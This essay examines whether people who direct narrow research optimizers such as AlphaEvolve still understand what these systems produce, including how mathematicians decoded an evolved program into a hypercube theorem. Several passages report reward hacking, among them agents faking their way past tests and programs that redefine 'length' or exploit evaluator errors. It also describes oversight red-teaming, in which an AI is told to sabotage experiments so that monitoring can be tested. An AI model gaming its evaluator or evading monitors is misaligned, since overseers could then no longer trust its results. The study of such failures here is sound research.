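# Whether people who direct narrow research optimizers still understand what is built

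## What counts as understanding, and how it might be lost

AI researchers and engineers increasingly use AI systems to write code, speed up the programs that run on computer chips, lay out circuits and search for proofs, and more recently to plan experiments and write up the results. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) collect statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. People still choose the goals of this work and approve what it produces. Whether they understand what they approve may depend a good deal on which kind of AI system they are directing.

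A narrow research optimizer only searches for a program, design or setting that does better on a measure people have fixed. For example, a tomato grower who wants to spend less on heating might build a computer simulation of the greenhouse, score heating controllers by the gas they burn in a year, and rule out any that let the temperature drop below 15 degrees. A program then tries a hundred thousand controllers overnight and returns the one that burns the least gas within that limit. Such a system can contain a language model and still be narrow, provided the model only proposes candidates and the system chooses among them by the fixed score.

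A research agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps throughout a research task. The same grower might ask one why the tomato harvest is poor. It would decide what to measure, run some trials, interpret them and write a report recommending, say, less water in June. The optimizer gives the grower a controller and a number, whereas the agent gives a conclusion that depends on a series of choices the grower did not make.

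An artifact is what either system returns, whether a program, a layout, a proof or a paper. The evaluator is the code or procedure that scores or accepts an artifact, and the metric is the number the evaluator returns. In the greenhouse example, the simulation is the evaluator and yearly gas use is the metric. A specification is a statement of what an artifact must do. People can test an artifact against it or prove that the artifact meets it. The 15-degree floor is a very small specification.

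### The artifact, the objective and the system

Understanding an artifact means knowing why it works, where it would fail and how to change it. The computer scientist Peter Naur gave an early and demanding account of this for software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is a by-product. He called this knowledge a theory, and said that a programmer who has it can explain how each part of the program relates to the real-world affairs it handles, justify why each part is the way it is, and respond constructively to requests for changes.

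Part of the evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and another group set out to extend it, using the full annotated code and extensive written design discussion. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's structure. The original group saw the problems instantly and offered simple solutions that fit the existing design. About ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the original group's advice, its structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless. This is only an anecdote, but in it, people who could read everything about the compiler still didn't understand it well enough to extend it soundly on their own.

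In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may go on running and giving useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. By that standard the grower's new controller was never alive, since no one ever held its theory. Naur also thought it strictly impossible to rebuild a theory from the documentation alone. If that holds for found artifacts, then decoding, which means working out why an artifact works after it has been found, may not succeed. Naur was thinking of large programs that need continual change, though, so his claim may not apply to a twenty-line heuristic.

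Someone can understand an artifact well and still misjudge the objective, meaning what the metric rewards and what it omits. The grower's metric counts gas and ignores humidity. A controller that saves gas by keeping the vents shut all winter would score well and give the crop mould, yet it could be easy to understand. Reward hacking is scoring well on a metric in a way that defeats its purpose. If the simulated thermometer sits beside the heater, the search may well find a controller that warms the thermometer in short bursts and lets the plants freeze, while technically obeying the 15-degree rule. Bodkin and colleagues mention examples of reward hacking in AI development, where agents leave an implementation incomplete or fake their way past failing tests.

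Understanding also extends to the whole system the artifact joins. The greenhouse might already have a controller that opens the vents at 24 degrees, while the new heating controller builds up warmth at midday. Each is sensible alone, but together they would send heat out through the open vents. In AI research, the surrounding system often includes the training of another model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw that gets that far is expensive, because removing it means training the model again, and people may never detect it.

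Nobody asks for complete understanding of all this. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose are strict by current standards, and they would require deep understanding of a piece of work's design and behaviour and good familiarity with its findings. But even they would require very little understanding of what inside the resulting model causes its behaviour, because the industry as a whole does not know.

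### Opaque is one thing, uncheckable another

An artifact is opaque when people cannot tell why it works by inspecting it. It is checkable when they can establish that it works without knowing why. Some artifacts are both, some are only one or the other, and some are neither, so people can sometimes trust an artifact that nobody can read.

| | Checkable | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A short routine that sorts a list. Anyone can follow it, and a test can compare its output with the right order. | A plain-language argument that a new training method will keep future models honest. Every step is clear, and no test available today settles it. |
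| Opaque | A formal proof running to millions of lines. No person can take it in, but a proof assistant (software such as Lean) can check every step. | A trained neural network's bare verdict that a conjecture is true, with no proof attached. |

The bottom row comes from a contrast in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024). In 1977 the mathematicians Appel and Haken proved the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a supercomputer took more than a month to work through. No human can check the full proof by hand. Yet Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program was doing at every stage, because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster.

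A neural network might learn to tell four-colourable graphs from others, make no mistakes in testing, and declare all 1,834 cases four-colourable after a minute. It may be right, but nobody knows what procedure it followed, so the only evidence for its verdict is its track record. Duede and Davey deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge. They propose having the opaque system output a proof and checking it with a transparent proof-checker. People can then know that the theorem is true, but this is still different from understanding why.

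An artifact that is hard to check can be made easy to check with little work. Verifying from scratch that a map is four-colourable is laborious, but an actual colouring is easy to verify by checking that the regions on either side of each border have different colours.

Opacity also depends on the person and the time. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for trusting its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which have too many steps, carried out too fast, for any group of people to follow. He thought they put science in an "anthropocentric predicament", in which people must evaluate methods that exceed their own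 abilities. An artifact that nobody understands today could be opaque only in the weaker sense, until someone decodes it. The definition applies to processes, so an opaque process can still have a readable product, as a network that nobody can interpret may write ten lines of Python that any programmer can follow.

### Three accounts of the loss

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing outputs for errors. They worry about a gap between how much oversight the work needs and how much people achieve. They list many factors that might widen it, including those behind the three main accounts of how understanding is lost.

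On one account, people lose understanding because they cannot read what is built. Automated research might contain errors that people have trouble noticing, or use novel mathematics. A similar, older worry motivates research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors.

Bodkin and colleagues expect people to lose understanding long before that because of the volume of changes. People may leave a perfectly readable change unread because so many others arrived the same week. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", as saying that people still read the code one or one and a half model generations ago, but now have to ask another copy of the model to read what the model wrote. Bodkin and colleagues also found that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output rose. The testimony comes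 from a handful of insiders at the companies where automation has gone furthest, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

The remaining account is about delegated judgment. A researcher who no longer decides which experiment to run, which result to believe or when to stop may no longer understand the work, even if every file in it is short and clear. Chan and colleagues suggest that researchers who do less of the work themselves could lose the ground-level knowledge they need to identify errors. Daniel Selsam, another OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, writes of colleagues depending on the models "even to perceive the world". Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course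 and approves. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition does not require the person to understand the work.

One way to tell these accounts apart would be to give a competent reviewer one artifact and a month with no other work. If the reviewer still can't explain why it works, the problem is the artifact itself. If the reviewer explains it easily but nobody at the laboratory ever had, the volume of artifacts is the more likely cause. If the reviewer understands the artifact fully but finds no one who can say why the agent ran this experiment and dropped four others, people had stopped making those judgments themselves. A laboratory could have all three problems at once.

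Chan and colleagues give reasons why automation might instead narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend that time on oversight. AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor an agent around the clock in ways employees would not accept. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes. Programmers have mostly moved from assembly, the low-level language of the machine, to higher-level languages, which let them build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

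### Drexler's case for control without reading

The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed this more hopeful view at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services with bounded tasks, whereas much earlier writing described a single agent pursuing its own goals. In Chapter 9, he argues that what a system does can be transparent and controllable even when its algorithms are opaque. His premises are roughly as follows.

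1. Deep learning produces opaque systems and may go on doing so. It would be unwise to plan on seeing inside them.
2. People can still know, within fuzzy bounds, what a system knows and can do. Information that was absent from its inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. Inference stretches this only so far, since no system could derive a Wikipedia article from physics data that contain no language. Skills far from a system's task will be absent too, so a vision system will not prove theorems.
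3. These limits carry over to systems with many parts. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, however the components encode their messages to one another.
4. Competitive systems must deliver results with limited time and computing power. Optimization therefore tends to squeeze out activity that is both costly and irrelevant to the task, and stronger optimization squeezes harder.
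5. Developers can shape what grows inside a system by what they supply from outside. Given an efficient external tool, such as a good physical model, a system under the right pressures will not develop its own equivalent, and people can then see when it uses the tool.
6. Developers can look inside indirectly. They can train another network to try to extract a particular kind of information from an opaque representation, or watch which services a system calls on. If a system that organizes food production starts asking about neurotoxins, that should trigger a warning, whether or not anyone can read its code.

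People can therefore have substantial understanding and control of a system while knowing little about the algorithms inside it. Drexler offers these as possible measures and does not claim that any one of them is necessary or sufficient.

Chapter 24 addresses the worry that competition will push people out of AI research because they slow it down, and that safety will suffer as a result. Drexler separates basic AI technology (algorithms, architectures, training methods, tools for building more AI) from applications that act on the world. Basic technology feeds back into further research, and that loop need not affect the world directly. People can participate inside the loop, where they can cause delay. They can also guide the research by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor such things as information flows, resource use and the capabilities of delivered components so that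 they can intervene. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so they need not slow it. A laboratory can therefore give up participation, run its basic research as fast as it likes, and keep the human roles on which safety depends.

A narrow research optimizer fits this picture almost exactly. The grower guided the search by choosing a metric and took no part in the hundred thousand trials. In other chapters, Drexler argues that designing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and that as automation proceeds, human work should shift from technical implementation towards describing tasks and evaluating performance. On this view, the understanding that matters is of the objective and the system, and people can have it even if they cannot read the artifact.

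The argument depends on a few assumptions. Guidance includes assessing results, so if agents take over the assessment, part of the guidance will have been automated. The separation of research from the world may also break down. Bodkin and colleagues point to recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involving models that neither company had publicly deployed. Chapter 24 leaves open what kinds of misbehaviour monitoring would have to detect, and it excludes world-oriented applications. Finally, the premise that information is absent gives less protection when the component is a language model trained on a large share of everything people have published.

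Drexler reviewed the report after the release of GPT-4 and judged that current applications of language models were consistent with chapter 9. But Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, and conceded that a single language model had turned out to provide many of them. Drexler also conceded that general agents looked easier to achieve than the report had supposed. Chapter 24 dealt with strongly recursive basic research, which Drexler thought had not yet occurred. That has begun to change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry.

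Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes a narrower argument to the same effect from the philosophy of science, using the old distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. In one case, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then worked out which measurements mattered most to the predictions, formulated a conjecture, constructed counterexamples, refined the conjecture and proved the result. The network plays no part in the proof. In another case, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than the best existing theory, and geophysicists used its predictions to find three physical quantities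 that the theory had neglected. They still had to justify the improved theory with the ordinary evidence for theories of its kind.

According to Duede, an opaque source does no harm when people justify its output independently. It does harm when they treat the output as a finding in its own right and have only the network's workings to support it. Not everyone accepts even this second claim. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the position that the justification for believing an algorithm's output can come from outside the algorithm. For optimizers, much then depends on what the independent check establishes. A timing test justifies the claim that a program is fast on the inputs tested, but it doesn't show whether the program gives the right answer on other inputs.

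### What would count as evidence

If unreadable artifacts are the main problem, specialists should often be unable to decode them even with ample time, and the artifacts should later fail in ways that someone who understood them would have foreseen. This account would be weaker if specialists decoded the artifacts quickly, or if opaque artifacts kept working as conditions changed.

If the volume account is right, serious defects will get past review, but a reviewer who later sees the same change on its own will catch them fairly easily. Chan and colleagues propose that companies go back over their defects and record how severe each was, how long it took to find and how much review it had received. A defect rate that held steady while output multiplied would be evidence against the account, although it could also mean that people had stopped finding the defects. Such figures also lag behind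 events.

Evidence on whether people lose understanding when they delegate judgment has to come largely from the people themselves. One test is whether those responsible for a result can explain, without AI help, why the work took the course it did and what would have changed their minds. Wrong conclusions drawn from code that ran correctly and passed its tests would be especially strong evidence that delegation erodes understanding. The evidence would point the other way if researchers who delegate nearly everything could still answer such questions and catch bad conclusions. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies track how far they use AI in high-stakes decisions, which would at least show how much judgment people are handing over.

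If Drexler is right, metrics, boundaries and outside monitoring will catch what matters. Chan and colleagues describe a fairly direct test, which they call oversight red-teaming. A company directs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether the oversight systems it already uses detect this. Reliable detection would support Drexler's view, while undetected sabotage would be strong evidence against it, as would evaluators that keep accepting reward hacks for months. Bodkin and colleagues object that the exercise tests automated monitors more than the understanding of the humans in the loop. A supporter of Drexler's view could reply that this is fine if the monitors work.

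## An evolved program that mathematicians had to decode

Drexler argues that people can control systems without reading them, but his argument doesn't settle what they lose by not reading. Mathematics is a good place to study this question because many of its objects can be checked even when they are opaque. A search may return a set of points or a table of numbers that appears to beat a record, and a short computation can confirm whether it does. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Google also uses on its own computing infrastructure, has returned many such objects. In one case, mathematicians analyzed the program that produced the object and ended up with a theorem.

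### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve is a narrow research optimizer that contains language models. It runs as a loop, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares to natural selection.

1. A person supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program (usually a naive one) and an evaluator, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify.
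2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better-scoring programs it has stored and puts them in a prompt, together with the problem statement and any advice from the person.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and returns a score, or several.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the program with its score and goes back to step 2.

The language model proposes the changes because random changes to a program's characters would nearly always break it. The model can write edits that run and build on the logic of the earlier programs.

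Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible, but no triangles and no loops of four. The usual approach is to start from a random network and add or remove links as long as the score improves, which often ends at a messy network that no small change can improve. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a short program can describe the best network here, while most of the messy ones may have no such description. Searching for a program that makes an object, rather than for the object itself, could therefore favour tidy objects, which people have a better chance of understanding.

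FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 predecessor at DeepMind, used the same loop to evolve a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, typically drawing millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve is more powerful and needs only thousands of samples, but it edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, so its programs take longer to read.

People can also ask for more or less readable results. In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each evolved program is a search procedure with a fixed time (say, 100 seconds) to improve on the best object so far. The final object may come from a chain of these procedures that people may be unable to interpret. In generalizer mode, a program has to build a good object of any size *n*, and the evaluator tests it on a range of sizes. This is harder, but a program that works at every size is more likely to contain a pattern that people can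 find.

### A cube hidden among card shuffles

A graph can represent every order of a deck of *n* numbered cards, with a dot for each order and a line between two dots if swapping two cards turns one order into the other. Four cards give 24 dots, and ten give more than three and a half million. Each line points towards the more disordered of its two orders, meaning the one with more pairs of cards the wrong way round. Mathematicians call this structure the Bruhat order, and it matters in several parts of algebra and geometry. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) is about how large a hypercube can sit inside it.

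A hypercube of dimension *d* has one corner for each of the 2^*d* settings of *d* on-off switches, and a line joins two corners if their settings differ in one switch. A square has dimension 2, and an ordinary cube has dimension 3. A hypercube counts here only if its corners are exactly the orders that lie on some upward route from one bottom order to one top order.

Swaps that share no cards give an obvious example. With six cards, someone can swap the first and second, the third and fourth, and the fifth and sixth, or leave any of these pairs alone. The swaps don't affect one another, so they act as three independent switches, and the eight resulting orders form a cube. With *n* cards, this gives dimension *n*/2, rounded down. Overlapping swaps of neighbouring cards, each made or skipped in a fixed sequence, give dimension *n* − 1. The mathematician Nathan Reading had raised this to *n*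 − 1 plus (*n* − 2)/2, rounded down, in a thesis.

All of these grow in proportion to *n*, and small cases gave little reason to expect faster growth. Ellenberg and colleagues counted the intervals (the sets of orders between a bottom and a top) for seven cards. They found that 93% of the intervals three steps high are hypercubes, but only 64 of the 313,063 that are nine steps high, and none of those ten steps high. Yet the cube that came out of the AlphaEvolve search has dimension (*n*/2) × log₂ *n* whenever *n* is a power of two.

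| Cards | Separate swaps | Overlapping neighbour swaps | Reading's thesis | Cube from the AlphaEvolve search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 16 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 1,023 | 1,534 | 5,120 |

No cube can have more than twice the dimension of the new one. A cube of dimension *d* needs 2^*d* different orders of the deck, and there are only *n*!, so *d* must be less than *n* log₂ *n*.

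The mathematicians wanted pairs of orders with a large *d-invariant* and had not asked for a cube. The d-invariant is a number that comes from a polynomial attached to the pair, and a computer can calculate it quickly. If the orders between the pair form a hypercube, the d-invariant is the hypercube's dimension. By hand, the mathematicians could reach 2*n* − 4 for even *n* and 2*n* − 5 for odd *n*, and they wanted to know whether any pair had a larger value.

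The mathematicians started with FunSearch and a cheap language model, and spent about $10 in all. Within half an hour, FunSearch was finding programs that came close to their own constructions. One run, scored only on decks of 11 cards, produced a few lines of code with a d-invariant of 17, which matched the best they had. The same program reached only 13 on 13 cards, but its score didn't reflect this because the evaluator had never tested that size. A new run that started from this program changed one line and reached 21. The mathematicians could read the code well enough to see which number in that line to vary. They tried other values by hand and found one that seemed to give 2*n* − 5 every time.

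The mathematicians then moved to AlphaEvolve. They scored each program by its average over every deck size from 10 to 50, and asked in the prompt for a general construction. After several hours, the best programs slightly exceeded 2*n* − 5 for most sizes, but their scores still grew in proportion to *n*. The mathematicians let it run overnight, and it found a program whose scores grew faster than *n*. The run had evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs, using language-model output that would have cost about $70 at public prices.

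### Several days of decoding

The group now had a program that performed well but had no idea why, one of its members recalls (Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*). They spent several days "decompiling" it, working back from the code to something with human meaning.

Much of the long program turned out not to matter. It included an optimization routine that the mathematicians believe almost never runs, and it searched through a large family of recursive constructions but always used the same one. The scores also provided a clue, because doubling the number of cards appeared to double the score and then add the original number of cards. Starting from a single card with a score of 0, this rule gives scores of 1, 4, 12 and 32 for 2, 4, 8 and 16 cards, which match the formula (*n*/2) × log₂ *n*.

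*Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?* (Williamson, 2026) reports that Jordan Ellenberg then noticed a simple description of the construction when *n* is a power of two. Counting from 0, each place in the deck holds the card whose number is the place's number with its binary digits reversed. With eight cards, place 1 is 001, which reverses to 100, so it holds card 4. The full order is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. This is the bottom of the cube, and the top is the same list read backwards.

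The mathematicians did not yet know that the orders in between formed a cube. For 8 and 16 cards, the polynomial had the form a cube would give, so they guessed that this held in general. They expected the proof to be hard, because even counting the orders between two given ones is usually difficult. But here they found an exact description of all the orders in between.

Four cards are enough to see the idea. Call 0 and 1 the low cards and 2 and 3 the high cards. The bottom order is 0, 2, 1, 3 and the top is 3, 1, 2, 0. The orders between them are exactly those with one low card and one high card in the first two places. Sixteen of the 24 orders qualify, and four switches produce them all:

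- swap the cards in the first two places;
- swap the cards in the last two places;
- swap the two low cards, wherever they are;
- swap the two high cards, wherever they are.

None of these disturbs the others, so together they make a cube of dimension 4.

With more cards, the same thing happens at more scales. An order of eight cards can be drawn as an 8 × 8 grid, with a mark in each column to show which card is in that place. The grid can be cut into blocks two wide and four high, or four wide and two high. An order belongs to the cube if every block, in both ways of cutting, contains exactly one mark. A block of twice that area then contains two marks, and exchanging them is one switch. For *n* cards, these double blocks come in log₂ *n* shapes, with *n*/2 blocks of each shape, which accounts for the dimension of (*n*/2) × log₂ *n*. One of the shapes gives the obvious cube of separate swaps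 between neighbours. The program had in effect found how to add the switches from the other shapes without any switch interfering with another.

Afterwards the mathematicians could prove the result for every power of two, not just the sizes they had tested. They could say which orders form the cube and explain its dimension. They could also adapt the construction to base 3 or any other base, where a similar argument works but gives a product of larger pieces instead of a cube. By Naur's standard, they hold the theory of this construction. They understand the program itself less completely, since some of its code probably does nothing, but this isn't certain. The gap doesn't affect the proof, which doesn't use the program.

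The mathematicians also found connections that no score would have revealed. Libedinsky's lay account, *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI* (2026), explains that the same evenly spread patterns are famous in numerical analysis, where people use them to choose sample points for estimating integrals, including in finance. The result also gave a new lower bound in the theory of cluster algebras, a different part of algebra.

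By decoding the program, the mathematicians also discovered a weakness in their metric. They searched the logs and found that earlier programs had already computed the digit-reversed orders but had dropped out of the search because they did badly on deck sizes that are not powers of two. The largest possible d-invariant never falls as cards are added, so the evaluator could have credited a program at each size with its best result at any smaller size, and the early programs would then have scored highly. The weakness did little harm, because AlphaEvolve reached the construction again by another route, but it was much easier to see once the group knew what the answer looked like. They had found the eight-card pair before the AI searches and had never noticed the binary pattern in it.

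### What eleven mathematicians read and what they skipped

Few users give a program this much attention. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. All were faculty or senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe. Some programmed well and others rarely wrote code. After a 45-minute introduction, each could work on any problem and ask the system's designers questions in a shared channel. The team interviewed participants after three or four weeks and analysed the interviews along with the messages and experiment records.

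All eight authors work at Google DeepMind, and the study evaluates an interface they designed themselves. It had no comparison group, and the participants faced no strict limits on computing. It also overlaps with the hypercube case, since it lists the hypercube paper among its outcomes, and one of its authors, Adam Zsolt Wagner, made essential contributions to the hypercube result and co-wrote the survey by Georgiev and colleagues. The study is therefore more useful for learning how people behave when they use such a tool than for judging how well the tool works.

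A single experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and participants did not try to read them all. They checked the chart of scores to see whether a run was still making progress, then looked at the objects the programs had built, preferably as pictures. Short AI-written summaries, which Bäuerle and colleagues describe as vague, helped them decide whether a program was worth opening. Bäuerle and colleagues recommend this approach because they consider inspecting the objects much more efficient than trying to understand every program.

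Participants wanted to understand some of what they found. One could not tell whether a good result was a lucky configuration or a new strategy. Another let a run continue to see whether simpler solutions would turn up. A third wanted to work out the idea behind one line of programs because it kept producing good results. They read programs closely when they suspected one contained an idea they could use elsewhere, and otherwise relied on the checks.

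Reward hacks were common. In one experiment, a program defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. A participant said that often, when the system seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". People caught hacks by sanity-checking the objects and by watching a short exploratory run before starting a long one. An AI reviewer also compared each setup with a list of known loopholes before launch. Georgiev and colleagues had a similar experience in their first experiment, where AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function. It kept producing wildly irregular functions that exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration.

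Those functions were easy to spot because their scores were impossibly high. A hack with a believable score would be harder to notice, and Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many hacks people found or estimate how many they missed. As a further safeguard, mathematicians can usually check the final object with separate code before they publish it.

The participants' objectives changed as they worked. One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. The score counted only the slices in a complete solution, so near misses scored nothing and gave the search no guidance. The participant asked about partial credit, but worried that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit with a heavy penalty for every missed edge. The new metric guided the search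 better but matched the goal less closely, and people had to keep that difference in mind when they read the scores.

Bäuerle and colleagues call this process *intentmaking*, which means finding out what one wants by running experiments and looking at the results. A metric stays fixed during a run, but people revise it between runs, often because they saw in the last run's results what the metric had left out. Searching with a narrow optimizer can therefore improve people's understanding of the objective even when they read none of the code.

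The case for leaving artifacts unread depends on people knowing what the evaluator measures, but some participants left part of that to an assistant in the interface. The assistant, built on a language model, drafted the starting program and the evaluator from a short description. One participant said they would have got nowhere if they had had to write the code. Another learned only late in the study that they could edit it by hand. When asked to change one function, the assistant sometimes damaged the rest of the evaluation code. A mathematician could therefore understand the problem perfectly without having read the code that represented it. Test runs with pictures caught some of the mistakes.

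### Results nobody has explained so easily

The usual way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers. *ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first improvement over Strassen's algorithm in 56 years.

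The method consists of a list of 48 products and a table for combining them into the answer. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Anyone with a computer can check the method by expanding the combined products and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. But the weights came from a numerical search and, unlike Strassen's method for 49 products, they do not show why 48 are enough.

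The computer algebra researchers Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon found a change of coordinates that turns the method into a version without complex numbers, which made it more widely usable. They started from AlphaEvolve's weights, though, and did not derive the method from a principle.

One FunSearch result has gone unexplained for longer. A cap set is a set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid where each coordinate has three possible values. FunSearch found a larger one in eight dimensions than any known before. Ellenberg, who spotted the pattern in the hypercube program, also worked on FunSearch. Yet he and his colleagues report that they have found no satisfying explanation for why this cap set is so large, and they think there may be none.

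Some objects may be large or efficient because of many small coincidences. If so, mathematicians could not decode them however long they tried, and there would be nothing to know beyond the check that they work. Georgiev and colleagues tried one problem about how closely a certain curve can resemble a flat-topped block. The best object for it is a function with 50,000 steps, which they call highly irregular and hard even to plot. It raised the best known bound from about 0.90 to 0.961.

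Georgiev and colleagues tried 67 problems and write that people could interpret and generalize the constructions in "many cases", but they give no count. Ellenberg and colleagues say that small improvements on known records are typically difficult to interpret. In January 2026, Williamson called the hypercube experience unusual and knew of no other case in which AlphaEvolve had solved a problem for every *n*. That is slightly too strong, because Georgiev and colleagues report a few other general constructions, but such results do seem rare. Papers also tend to feature the constructions that somebody managed to explain.

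The readability of the results depended partly on what the mathematicians asked for, and more readable programs could perform worse. One of the 67 problems was to overlap a set of thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction within an hour or two, using arrangements with no evident pattern. When Georgiev and colleagues asked for short, human-readable programs that work for any number of triangles, the results were worse than the known construction for large numbers of triangles. They got good general programs only after suggesting the known construction as a starting point.

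Even partial decoding can be useful. In a problem about Nikodym sets, which are sets of points defined by the lines they contain, AlphaEvolve proposed a hard-to-analyse construction built from complicated surfaces. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added their own ideas, and produced a better construction. In another problem, the output of a search looked like a set of bell curves, which led them to a new theorem. For both results, they studied the object the evolved program had built and did not need to understand the program itself.

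Georgiev and colleagues didn't always do the decoding themselves. For a related problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve produced so many promising constructions in three dimensions that checking them by hand would have been tedious. They gave the constructions to Deep Think, another Google AI system, which derived formulas for their sizes, along with proofs. They compared the formulas with computed sizes, and in one case used a third AI system to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. Zhao and colleagues try to automate the whole step from an evolved program to a written explanation.

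In four dimensions, the proofs were too hard for the formalization system, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians had to check the proofs themselves. When they looked closely at the construction, they found it was nearly the same as one already in the literature.

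## Faster kernels, scheduling rules and circuits tested by machine

The mathematicians who decoded the hypercube program wanted a theorem, but engineers who run the same kind of search usually want faster software, which they can deploy without knowing why it is fast. They rely on tests instead, so it matters what the tests establish.

### How engineers search for a faster kernel

A kernel is a short routine that does the heavy arithmetic on an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or Google's TPU that does thousands of calculations at once. Training or running a language model consists largely of running a few kernels repeatedly, so a small gain in one of them can save a lot of money. A programmer can compute the same result in many ways, such as by reordering the steps, changing the size of the blocks in which data moves between memory and processor, or dividing the work differently among threads,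 the sequences of instructions that the chip runs in parallel. The best choices depend on the chip. *KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve Team, 2025) reports that tuning for a single hardware platform takes two to eight weeks of expert work.

An automated search replaces most of that work with a loop:

1. A language model proposes a new version of the kernel.
2. A compiler turns it into machine code. If this fails, the error message goes back to the model.
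3. The evaluator runs the kernel and a trusted reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The reference is usually a slower but clearer program in PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks.
4. If the outputs match, the evaluator times the kernel. Fast versions become the starting point for the next round.

The reference implementation serves as the specification, but the kernel's outputs only have to match it approximately. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The metric is running time, and no step requires anyone to be able to read the kernel.

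### Four changes that Google deployed

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes four uses of the system on Google's own infrastructure. The gains below come from that paper, except the figure for the attention kernel, which comes from Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | A simulator, a test on recent workloads outside the search, and measurements after deployment |
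| The block sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel | 23% average speedup, and 1% off the training time of Google's Gemini models | Timing on real TPUs, including input sizes outside the search |
| The attention kernel of a widely used model | Up to 32.5% speedup | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then human experts |
| An arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Removes unnecessary bits | Verification methods and TPU designers |

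The scheduling rule is short enough to explain in full. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if much of its processor is idle, so the idle capacity is stranded. Borg, Google's scheduling system, gives each available machine a score for each new job and prefers the highest. Let *c* be the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's score is

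−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

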